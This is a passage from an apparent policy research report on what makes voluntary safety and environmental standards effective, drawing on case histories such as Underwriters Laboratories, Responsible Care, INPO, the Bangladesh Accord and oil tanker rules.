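The gatekeeper must therefore control something that most firms need. Medical researchers need publications for their careers, and drug companies want publications that will persuade doctors. Most British firms never bid for a government contract, so *s* is zero for them, however strictly the government enforces its rule. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* similarly argues that the effect of a purchasing rule for DNA depends on the government's share of demand. A purchasing rule would also have little effect on an AI developer that sold only a small part of its output to the government.

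Checking must also be easy enough for the gatekeeper to do it properly. Editors could easily see whether a trial had a registration number, but they had to read the entry to learn whether the researchers had registered late or left out the main outcome. Journals published many such trials. Like the DNSSEC operators, many researchers met only the condition that somebody checked. Cities avoided the problem because LEED's own reviewers did the checking. The biggest improvement in the new American DNA policy is probably NIST's testing, since the 2024 version relied on suppliers' own declarations.

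Finally, those who refuse a requirement must have no alternative. If one medical journal had acted alone, it would have lost good trials to its competitors. The committee's members set the same deadline, and many other journals later adopted the rule, according to *Surgical trials and trial registers*. Researchers could still publish in less prominent journals, which may be why 39% of trials in MEDLINE were unregistered, compared with 28% in the leading journals, although the two studies used different methods. DNA buyers have more alternatives. By IFP's count, 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States and 33% are in China, and a privately funded laboratory can order from any of them.

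A requirement can still affect more than the firms it covers if most of the cost of complying is paid only once. A DNA company that installs screening software for its grant-funded customers can screen all its other orders for almost nothing. But it has to pay for each customer check separately, so the American policy will probably spread sequence screening more widely than customer screening.

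## Histories of liability, insurance and legal backing

Courts and insurers can make it expensive for a firm to have ignored a voluntary standard once somebody gets hurt. A standard can gain legal or financial backing in five ways. Judges may treat it as evidence of reasonable care, insurers may charge less to firms that follow it, and a legislature may shield those firms from lawsuits. A contract can also make the standard an enforceable promise, or a statute can make it compulsory. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from the histories of particular standards.

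### What a standard is worth in court

In American negligence law, a firm that causes harm is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Judges and juries often look to an industry's customs and written standards to decide what was reasonable, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a firm can follow custom and still be found negligent. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, which cost little compared with the cargo lost without one, even though most tugboats had none.

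The usual test for carelessness is the Hand formula, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems. Under this formula, a firm is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose testing the air in a plant's storage tanks costs $2,000 a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 million accident. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so a plant that skips the test is careless even if all its rivals skip it too. A written standard makes carelessness easier to prove because it shows that the plant could have known about both the danger and the remedy. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that ignoring a voluntary private standard can count as evidence of carelessness.

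Following a standard protects a firm less reliably. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate will almost never decide an American negligence case on its own, although the paperwork behind it may help the defence. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, courts treat meeting even a government standard as only evidence of care, although they treat breaking one as negligence in itself. So the liability a firm avoids by adopting a standard, *L* in the earlier sum, amounts only to a somewhat better chance of winning if the firm is ever sued.

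The saving also depends on which standard the firm picks. American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001, the international standard for information security, when they decide whether a company protected its data reasonably. They prefer a cybersecurity framework from NIST. Trout and colleagues suggest this is because NIST's text is free and comes from a US government body. A standard that is popular with customers may therefore do little to protect its adopters in court.

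Adopting a standard can even add to a firm's legal risk by exposing it to a charge it couldn't otherwise face. Marchant points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it.

### American fears about ISO 14001 audits

Certification can also add to a firm's legal risk, because an ISO 14001 audit may expose violations. Delmas (2002), in *The diffusion of environmental management standards*, reports that American firms feared audit reports would become a "smoking gun" in environmental lawsuits. Records of minor failures that broke no law might still help an opponent, and a court can hold the firm to its written environmental policy.

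In December 1999, 52% of the 14,106 sites with ISO 14001 certificates were in Western Europe and only 4.5% were in the United States. Delmas argues that European firms had less to fear from their regulators than American firms did. Some German authorities eased enforcement for sites registered under the European Union's own environmental scheme, which has much in common with ISO 14001. Six governments also helped with the cost, spending a total of 35 million ecus (the euro's forerunner) between 1995 and 1997 to encourage smaller companies to join that scheme.

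To find out what American firms thought, Delmas sent a questionnaire to 152 companies that already held certificates and received 55 replies. These were the shares that called each factor a constraint:

| Constraint | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of support from top management | 77% |
| Cost of designing the system | 75% |
| Lack of flexibility from regulators | 69% |
| Uncertainty about how regulators would use audit findings | 62% |
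| Possible legal penalties after disclosing a violation | 60% |

Legal fears were common, but cost and weak support from management were more common. This ranking is shaky because the paper's text and its table describe the answer scale as running in opposite directions. If the text is right, the order reverses. A bigger problem is that all 55 firms had obtained certification, so their answers can't show why other firms chose not to.

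Another, simpler explanation for low uptake is that few American customers asked for certificates. Only 32% of the firms rated a customer's requirement as an important reason for getting one. Legal rewards mattered to even fewer firms. The prospect of fewer fines was important to 27%, and cheaper insurance to 15%.

ISO 14001 spread slowly at first in countries with many environmental law firms, which gives some support to the idea that fear of litigation delayed adoption. Companies there may have waited to see how regulators and opponents used the audits. By mid-1997, 19 American states had passed laws to keep environmental audit reports out of court, though it was unclear whether courts would honour them. Comparing certification in those states with certification elsewhere would have tested this explanation better than asking companies that had already adopted the standard.

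### Ohio's safe harbour for cybersecurity

Keeping audit reports out of court removes a penalty for adopting a standard, but Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act goes further and rewards adoption. It gives a business a defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach, provided the business had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law lists several, including NIST's framework, the ISO 27000 family and the Center for Internet Security's controls. What a business must do depends on its size and the sensitivity of its data. It must also keep up with revisions to the framework it uses.

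The protection covers tort claims, such as negligence, but not claims that a business broke a contract. The business must also prove in court that its programme conformed, and it cannot settle the question in advance by obtaining a certificate. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut offered a weaker reward the same year, protecting businesses only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish misconduct.

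No published study seems to have examined whether any of these laws made businesses more likely to adopt a framework. One obstacle is that a business can follow NIST's framework without telling anyone, so there is no register of adopters. A researcher would need survey data from businesses in Ohio and similar states, ideally including data from before 2018.

A safe harbour of this kind would probably attract mainly businesses that were already close to complying. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit over a breach, and the suit would cost it $3 million. Its expected loss is $60,000 a year. If the defence would defeat 40% of such suits, the law is worth $24,000 a year to the company. That wouldn't justify spending $50,000 a year on better security, but it could justify spending $15,000 on documentation and minor repairs if the company's security were already good. A rise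 in adoption would therefore overstate the improvement in security.

### How fire insurers built a safety label

Insurers can reward compliance with a standard without waiting for a lawsuit, because they decide each year whom to cover and at what price. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, is the classic example.

Electricity was a problem for insurers in the early 1890s. Chicago was preparing a world's fair with miles of new wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, says the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to examine the wiring, and they insured the fair partly because of his inspections. Merrill had earlier proposed a testing service to his employer, an association of Boston fire insurers, which turned him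 down.

In 1894 William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station with two employees, $350 of equipment and money from two regional insurers' associations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The first test, on an asbestos insulating paper, showed that it resisted fire but absorbed moisture and didn't insulate. Because the laboratory sent its findings to insurers, manufacturers had a reason to care about them. When it criticised some of the standard fire sprinklers of the day, their makers visited and began making the improvements.

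Test reports were useful to insurers but not to shoppers. In 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed 602 people. The theatre's extinguishers were tubes holding about ten cents' worth of baking soda. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, how easily such devices could be sold helped inspire the label that Merrill introduced in 1906. A product had to pass laboratory tests to earn the label, and inspectors then kept visiting the factory to check that later batches matched the sample. Manufacturers could tell customers that a labelled product was safe and might lower their insurance premiums.

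The insurers stopped funding UL in 1917, and it came to depend on manufacturers' fees. One insurance official had worried that lawsuits over UL's decisions would involve the insurers too. Relying on fees from the firms whose products it tested gave UL a reason to be lenient, but it charged whether or not a product passed, and councils that included many prominent insurance men had to approve its findings. Around 1916, roughly half of the products it tested failed.

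Underwriters Laboratories' output of labels rose from fifty million a year in 1915 to fifty million a month in 1923. This twelvefold increase doesn't measure uptake, because Americans were also buying far more electrical goods and nobody seems to have counted the unlabelled ones.

#### From label to law

Fire insurers had also helped create the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes for wiring and buildings. Under a 1914 agreement, UL judged devices while the association and the insurers' national board handled other parts of the work. Cities and states could then adopt a code without testing anything themselves. According to UL (2015), model codes for electrical, building and fire safety now often require equipment that a testing body has listed or labelled.

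Local law could also reward compliance with a standard without requiring it. One Oklahoma town's code treats meeting Underwriters Laboratories (UL) standards as "prima facie evidence" of safety, so the equipment counts as safe unless someone shows otherwise.

Trout and colleagues' statement that the law has never required compliance with UL standards is true of most household goods but too simple for workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, had rules that stated or implied that only UL or one rival, Factory Mutual, could certify certain products. Other laboratories complained that this cost them business, and they needed the government to change the rules before they could compete. In 1988 OSHA replaced both names in 23 provisions with any "nationally recognized testing laboratory".

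A voluntary standard can become law quickly. In late 1996 UL published a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. The National Electrical Code required them from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, and they credit such standards with saving lives. The devices probably helped, but a fall over 23 years could have many causes, and most older houses aren't required to have them.

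#### Why insurers cared about fire

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had an advantage that many safety standards lack, because insurers were already paying for fires and saved money whenever a better product prevented one. The same motive limited what UL tested for. Its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools because asbestos resists fire. Asbestos dust later killed many people who breathed it in, but fire insurers didn't cover those deaths.

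By contrast, no equivalent of UL grew up around nanotechnology, though Marchant says that some insurers required nanotechnology firms to have risk-management programmes. *AI Insurance* (Tournas and Bowman, 2021) recounts that large insurers published reports in the 2000s warning that tiny engineered particles could become the next asbestos. In 2010 an American insurer, Lexington, launched a special policy for firms that made them. The policy seems to have disappeared, and Tournas and Bowman suggest that there was little need for it, since nobody had publicly reported significant claims. Insurers may build and enforce a standard only where losses are frequent enough for them to see how much money it saves.

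### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Nobody had to pay for a loss when a website ignored Do Not Track. A browser with the setting switched on added a short line to every page request, which the site could read and ignore. In February 2012, American advertising companies promised at a White House event to honour such a signal. Regulators and members of Congress had been pressing for one, so the companies had reason to think refusing might lead to a law.

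The promise didn't last. Later that year Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers argued that the signal no longer showed what a user had chosen, and their trade alliance told members they could ignore it. The committee writing the standard also couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. No federal law followed, and the companies that had ignored the signal faced no penalty.

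A 2013 California law required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals from browsers, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored them. The standard already had some publicity and the support of several large browsers, so its failure after this law suggests that disclosure alone gave websites little reason to change.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser sends a signal, and the site is supposed not to sell or share the visitor's data. The main difference is its legal backing. California's privacy law gives residents the right to refuse the sale of their data, and its regulations require businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid refusal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring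 the signal. Several other states, including Colorado, now require businesses to honour it.

In October 2025, California also passed a law requiring browsers to offer the signal from January 2027. Firefox and Brave already offered it voluntarily, but Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari had not built it in.

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are about as similar as two real standards get, so their different fates are good evidence that legal force matters. But legal force wasn't the only difference. "Do not sell my data" is a narrower and clearer request than "do not track me", and California's statute supplied the definitions that the Do Not Track committee had failed to agree on. By 2020, websites had also built systems to comply with Europe's privacy law, which made it cheaper to respond to a signal.

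Comparing how the same websites treat visitors from different states would better separate the effect of legal backing from the effects of cost and clarity. A visitor from California and one from a state without a privacy law can send identical opt-out signals to the same site on the same day. If the site stops selling only the Californian's data, neither cost nor clarity can explain the difference.

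### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

A contract can make a standard legally binding even where the state does little to enforce its own rules. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited some of the factories inside but had not assessed the building's structure.

Within months, foreign clothing companies set up two programmes to inspect their Bangladeshi suppliers. More than 200 companies, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. Fewer than 30 North American companies, led by Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both programmes ran for five years and used very similar technical standards, so they differed mainly in who could enforce the companies' promises.

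| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Signed the agreement and shared control | Had no power to enforce it |
| If a company broke its promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | The Alliance could expel it |
| Paying for repairs | Companies had to make sure that factories could afford them | Companies could offer loans |
| Factories that refused repairs | Lost all signatories' business | Lost all members' business |
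| Reported repairs, 2018 | About 85% of the problems first found | 93% at factories still in the programme |

In 2016 the unions brought two companies to arbitration for failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million.

The repair figures don't show that binding promises produced more repairs. The Alliance's figure is higher, but it comes from several months later and excludes the factories the Alliance had suspended. The Accord also covered more than twice as many factories. Many factories supplied members of both programmes, and each programme accepted some of the other's inspections, so their results are hard to separate.

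A third group of roughly 1,500 factories supplied neither set of companies and came under a government programme instead. They had finished well under half of their repairs when the Accord and the Alliance were reporting near completion. These factories were often smaller and poorer, which must account for some of the gap, but they also had no large foreign customer threatening to leave. Both the Accord and the Alliance made that threat, which may explain why their results were so similar.

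The best measurement of effects comes from the economist Laura Boudreau's experiment in 84 factories, where the Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at some factories earlier than at others. Enforcement made factories more likely to comply and slightly improved some measures of safety, without reducing wages or employment. Buyers can therefore improve conditions without a contract that unions can enforce. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the Accord's contract, and companies chose which programme to join, so the effect of the contract's legal force remains unmeasured.

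The effect of the Accord's legal force on who joined is easier to see. Gap, which feared lawsuits in American courts, said it would sign if the arbitration terms changed. A few American companies did sign, among them PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, but most stayed out. As with ISO 14001, legal risk seems to have put off American firms more than European ones. Even so, the stricter Accord attracted about seven times as many companies as the Alliance. The Alliance closed in 2018, while the Accord's signatories agreed on successors in 2021 and 2023 and extended the scheme to Pakistan.

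### What case histories can prove

A history is most useful for explaining a particular decision. Gap stated its objection to the Accord before it refused to sign, and California named the ignored signal in its case against Sephora. This is more direct evidence of motive than a correlation across 85 countries. A single example from a history can also disprove a general claim. The Accord attracted 200 companies, so firms don't always avoid legally enforceable promises.

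Histories can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and people don't choose their subjects at random. UL prospered for more than a century and commissioned a book about itself, while the nanotechnology policy got little more than a few lines in a journal article. Anyone who judged insurers' influence from UL alone would overestimate it.

A fairer test would list standards before anyone knew which would succeed, note which had legal backing, and track whether each was adopted. Arizona State University's catalogue of 634 AI soft-law programmes could be used to test the effect of some kinds of backing, since it already records which programmes mention enforcement. Tournas and Bowman found that none of the programmes involved insurance, so the catalogue couldn't be used to test the influence of insurers.

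## Studies comparing what adopters signed with what they did

A catalogue of standards can show who adopted each one, but not whether they followed it. Checking that requires a record of conduct that doesn't come from the scheme and also covers firms that never joined. Such a record exists for American chemical plants because, since 1987, all but the smallest have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

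### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Away from the plants, people didn't distinguish one company from another, so even a careful company suffered for its rivals' accidents. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

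Responsible Care consisted of six codes with more than 100 management practices, which required activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how large they should be, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. Nobody outside the company had to check the answers. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

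King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated normal emissions for a plant based on its size, line of business and the year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

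Members were larger and better known than non-members. They also polluted more than was normal for their size and line of business, as the theory of adverse selection predicts for a scheme without checks. King and Lenox warn that members may only have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

After joining, members cut their emissions no faster than other firms. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly, by a margin about three times its standard error. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it would probably have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers found no evidence that the programme helped, but the results don't establish that it did harm.

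The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. King and Lenox compared the years before and after Responsible Care began and found that non-members' yearly rate of reduction had risen by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. They suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. Anyone looking only at members' totals could have credited the programme with the improvement.

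Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought these results unreliable, partly because King and Lenox had estimated plants' sizes from poor production data. They also wanted to separate the effect of membership from firms' reasons for joining. A firm joins on behalf of all its plants, so if pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used this kind of variation in membership to estimate the programme's effect on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001.

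Responsible Care members' air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year in the raw figures, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for each plant's earlier pollution and its owner's reasons for joining. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. The researchers assumed that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the owner's others, which may not always be true. Still, neither of two teams using different methods found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

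The programme may have had more effect on accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite earlier research estimating that membership reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001 by 0.66 to 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Companies had a reason to follow the safety codes even though nobody was checking, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own staff, while legal emissions mostly affect the neighbours.

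The programme also required members to disclose certain policies to the public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

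### Expulsion and who joins

If a lack of penalties explains why dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, schemes that expel members should attract cleaner ones. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 on four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox's *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members.

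Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations, since they also differed in industry, customers and rules. But the results do show that voluntary programmes don't always attract the worst performers.

Expelling members is hard for a trade association because it depends on their fees. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, enforced the code it started in 1991. The association terminated three memberships in 1995, when companies refused to submit their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more after it began to require on-site audits.

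The distributors could be strict because their suppliers were demanding checks anyway. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to examine the firms that handled their products, and a shared audit spared each distributor a separate audit by every manufacturer. Nash also reports interviews at 16 mid-sized members of Responsible Care. Some had done little inside their own plants beyond writing down what they already did, but all 16 had begun to audit the carriers that transported their chemicals.

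### After outside certification became compulsory

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require every member to be certified by an outside auditor, starting in 2005. Phillips, who ran the council's Responsible Care programme, explained that 87% of its requirements had gone beyond the law in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Progress had also levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Some members objected that audits would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork.

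The change allowed researchers to test what outside certification adds to an existing code. They compared how members' plants and other chemical plants changed over the same years. For example, if yearly accidents per 100 plants fell by three among members and by two elsewhere, the researchers would attribute a reduction of one to certification.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied this method to 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers emissions from 821 plants over the same years and also reports no discernible effect. An earlier version suggested a reduction, so the result may depend on the method. Neither study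 rules out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

These auditors were checking management systems, so it would be wrong to conclude from their audits that outside checks are useless. Nash explains that a review under the earlier, optional scheme confirmed that a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not that the plan worked. The compulsory version extended this general kind of audit to all members. It also changed less than it might seem, because more than 60% of members had already gone through the optional reviews and three-quarters of the requirements were already law.

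The stricter rule may have affected which companies stayed. Nash reports that the association had 191 member companies in 2000, and Phillips reports just over 120 in 2006, though these still had about 90% of American production capacity. The fall fits the prediction that members with high compliance costs leave when a scheme tightens its rules. Mergers and an economic downturn could also explain it, and the totals don't show whether the companies that left were the dirtier ones.

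### Inspections and grades in nuclear power

The nuclear industry's scheme gave outsiders less information than Responsible Care did but put much more pressure on its members. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the industry then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended.

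About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other companies visits each American nuclear plant. The team reads the paperwork, watches operators at work and sees how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, then gives the plant a numerical grade. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives see one another's at an annual conference, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of all the other companies. Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, lists this involvement of chief executives among the reasons the institute works, along with its independence and its exclusive focus on nuclear safety.

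The industry's collective insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems.

INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". A company that ignores its peers knows that INPO could report it to the commission.

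Nuclear operators also had more reason than chemical companies to accept this treatment. There were few of them, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator had less to fear from a careless rival, and the cost of delay, *D* in the earlier adoption sum, was small. They also shared losses. Under American law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's private insurance, every operator has to contribute. Reddy, a commentator on AI insurance, sees this as a reason for them to monitor each other.

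INPO's reputation rests on weaker evidence than the criticism of Responsible Care does. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of schemes in concentrated industries. American reactors became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO also keeps its grades secret, so outside researchers cannot check whether they predict trouble.

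### Reporting mistakes in aviation

Aviation relies more on learning about errors early than on grading companies. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

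In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty. American firms feared the opposite from ISO 14001 audits. Airlines later began to pool data from their aircraft as well.

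*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats aviation and nuclear power as models for AI companies' own safety bodies. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing data, because aircraft, training and regulation improved too. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because pilots file more of them when they trust the system more.

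### Disasters as triggers

Responsible Care, INPO and the pilots' reporting system all followed disasters. The American Petroleum Institute likewise launched its environmental code in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. A disaster makes regulation more likely and, where the public can't tell companies apart, damages all of them. Companies that could have ignored a rival's poor safety then have a reason to act together.

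Deaths alone don't lead an industry to adopt a code of this kind. Nash cites a 1998 estimate that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, yet the drug industry had no plans for one. People knew from experience that medicines helped them and thought fairly well of the companies that made them. Lists of industry schemes leave out the disasters that produced no scheme, so they make disasters look like a more reliable trigger than they are.

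A disaster also does not determine how strict the resulting scheme will be. Bhopal killed thousands of people and led to a code without outside checks, while Three Mile Island killed nobody in the short term and led to INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission proposed INPO as a model for the oil industry. The commission argued that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers, in a passage quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported that the American Petroleum Institute had begun work on a programme with outside audits. But the institute was the industry's lobbying body, whereas INPO worked only on safety. Two years after the explosion, the commission's former members gave the industry a C+ for progress, according to Schrope's *Government and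 Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* (2012).

### What certified plants do

Studies of ISO 14001 are more favourable to voluntary standards than studies of Responsible Care. In a 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with clean-air law. They tried to correct for the possibility that law-abiding facilities were more likely to get certified.

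Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi (2021), in *The impact of ISO 14001 on firm environmental and economic performance*, followed 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018. Adopting the standard was associated with lower carbon emissions per unit of output. The effect was larger for companies in countries with low public concern for the environment, perhaps because those companies had more easy improvements left to make.

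Other studies have found no improvement. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) selected 94 relevant and rigorous studies from 2,796 papers for their review, *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*. They found contradictory results, partly because researchers had measured very different things, from a company's image to its waste. They also thought the literature as a whole was too optimistic, since many studies used similar methods and concentrated on the standard's benefits.

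Companies with the same certificate can differ widely in how closely they follow the standard, which average effects don't show. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 certificates. All of the firms had satisfied an auditor, but some followed the required procedures in their daily work while others largely kept them for the audit. Firms followed the procedures more closely if their customers cared about the standard, monitored compliance and were likely to punish failure. Managers reported on their own firms, so the survey probably understates how often firms cheat. But the results suggest that suppliers will often neglect the procedures when a buyer asks for a certificate and never visits.

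The EPA offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations, disclose them and correct them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which of the plants that committed to this self-policing later complied better with clean-air law. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on American plants covered by that law. Plants were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to keep it.

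Plants were also more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that threats can weaken people's sense of duty. A simpler explanation is that plants that promised without a threat were more willing from the start. Either way, close inspection seems to help more than threatening plants into promising.

### Oil tankers and two kinds of rule

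The schemes above differ in too many ways to show how much verifiability matters by itself. Oil tankers provide a fairer test, because the same ships faced two kinds of rule about the same pollution.

After unloading, a tanker takes on seawater to stay stable. If the crew puts this water in the cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil, and crews used to pump the mixture into the sea. International rules set limits on how much oil a ship could discharge per mile and per voyage. Later rules required equipment instead. Large new tankers had to have separate seawater tanks, and many older ones had to fit either these or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil to leave less oil behind.

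Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, found that many tankers broke the limits on discharging oil, but by 1991 well over 90% had the equipment that the rules required for their age. Cost can't explain the difference, since separate tanks added millions of dollars to the price of a new ship and left less room for cargo. Mitchell's explanation is that a captain could discharge oil at night, far from land, and nobody could trace the slick to the ship. But port inspectors, builders, insurers and the private societies that certify ships as seaworthy could all see whether a ship had separate tanks.

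The comparison holds the industry, period and type of pollution constant, which makes it the best evidence that verifiability affects conduct. But the rules came from treaties, so they show what makes shipowners obey a binding rule rather than adopt a voluntary one. The rules also differed in more than visibility. An owner installs tanks once, whereas a crew has to obey a discharge limit on every voyage, and governments could refuse to let a ship without the equipment leave port. A voluntary standard with equally visible requirements but no such penalty might be obeyed much less.

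### Why the results differ

After 2005, Responsible Care's members had outside audits much like those for ISO 14001, yet only the ISO studies found improvements. This may be partly because plants chose whether to adopt ISO 14001, and those keener to improve were probably more likely to do so. The chemical association imposed certification on companies that had joined for other reasons, including some that had voted against it. If researchers have not fully corrected for this difference in who got certified, they will have overestimated the effect of the ISO standard.

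The studies also measured different conduct. Potoski and Prakash looked at legal compliance, which regulators already enforce through inspections and penalties. A manager who learns of a permit breach from an audit has a problem that could lead to a fine, whereas lawful emissions found in an audit cost the company little.

A management system may therefore mainly help managers do what they already have a reason to do. That would explain why members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents in the early years but no less pollution, and why Chinese firms followed their procedures when customers were watching. It would also fit the findings of Arocena and colleagues' study, because using less fuel saves money as well as reducing carbon emissions. INPO combined expert inspection with peers, an insurer and a regulator who could all penalize bad results. This explanation is tentative because it comes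 from comparing a handful of schemes after their results were known.

### When an easy check misses the hazard

Even if people obey visible rules and ignore invisible ones, writing only visible rules may not prevent the most harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet releases 100 tonnes of oil a year, of which 40 come from seawater in cargo tanks and the rest from sources such as engine-room waste. A rule requiring separate tanks, obeyed by 95% of ships, would prevent 38 tonnes, while a ban on all discharges, obeyed by 20%, would prevent 20. But if only 15 of the 100 tonnes came from cargo tanks, the tank rule would prevent about 14 tonnes, less than the ban, even though inspectors would still report 95% compliance with it.

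Equipment also has to work without the crew's cooperation. Separate tanks do, because the seawater never touches the cargo. Ships must also carry a device that removes oil from engine-room waste water. An inspector can easily see that the device is there, but some crews have bypassed it with a "magic pipe" that carries the waste into the sea. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million in a case that began when a newly hired engineer reported such a pipe.

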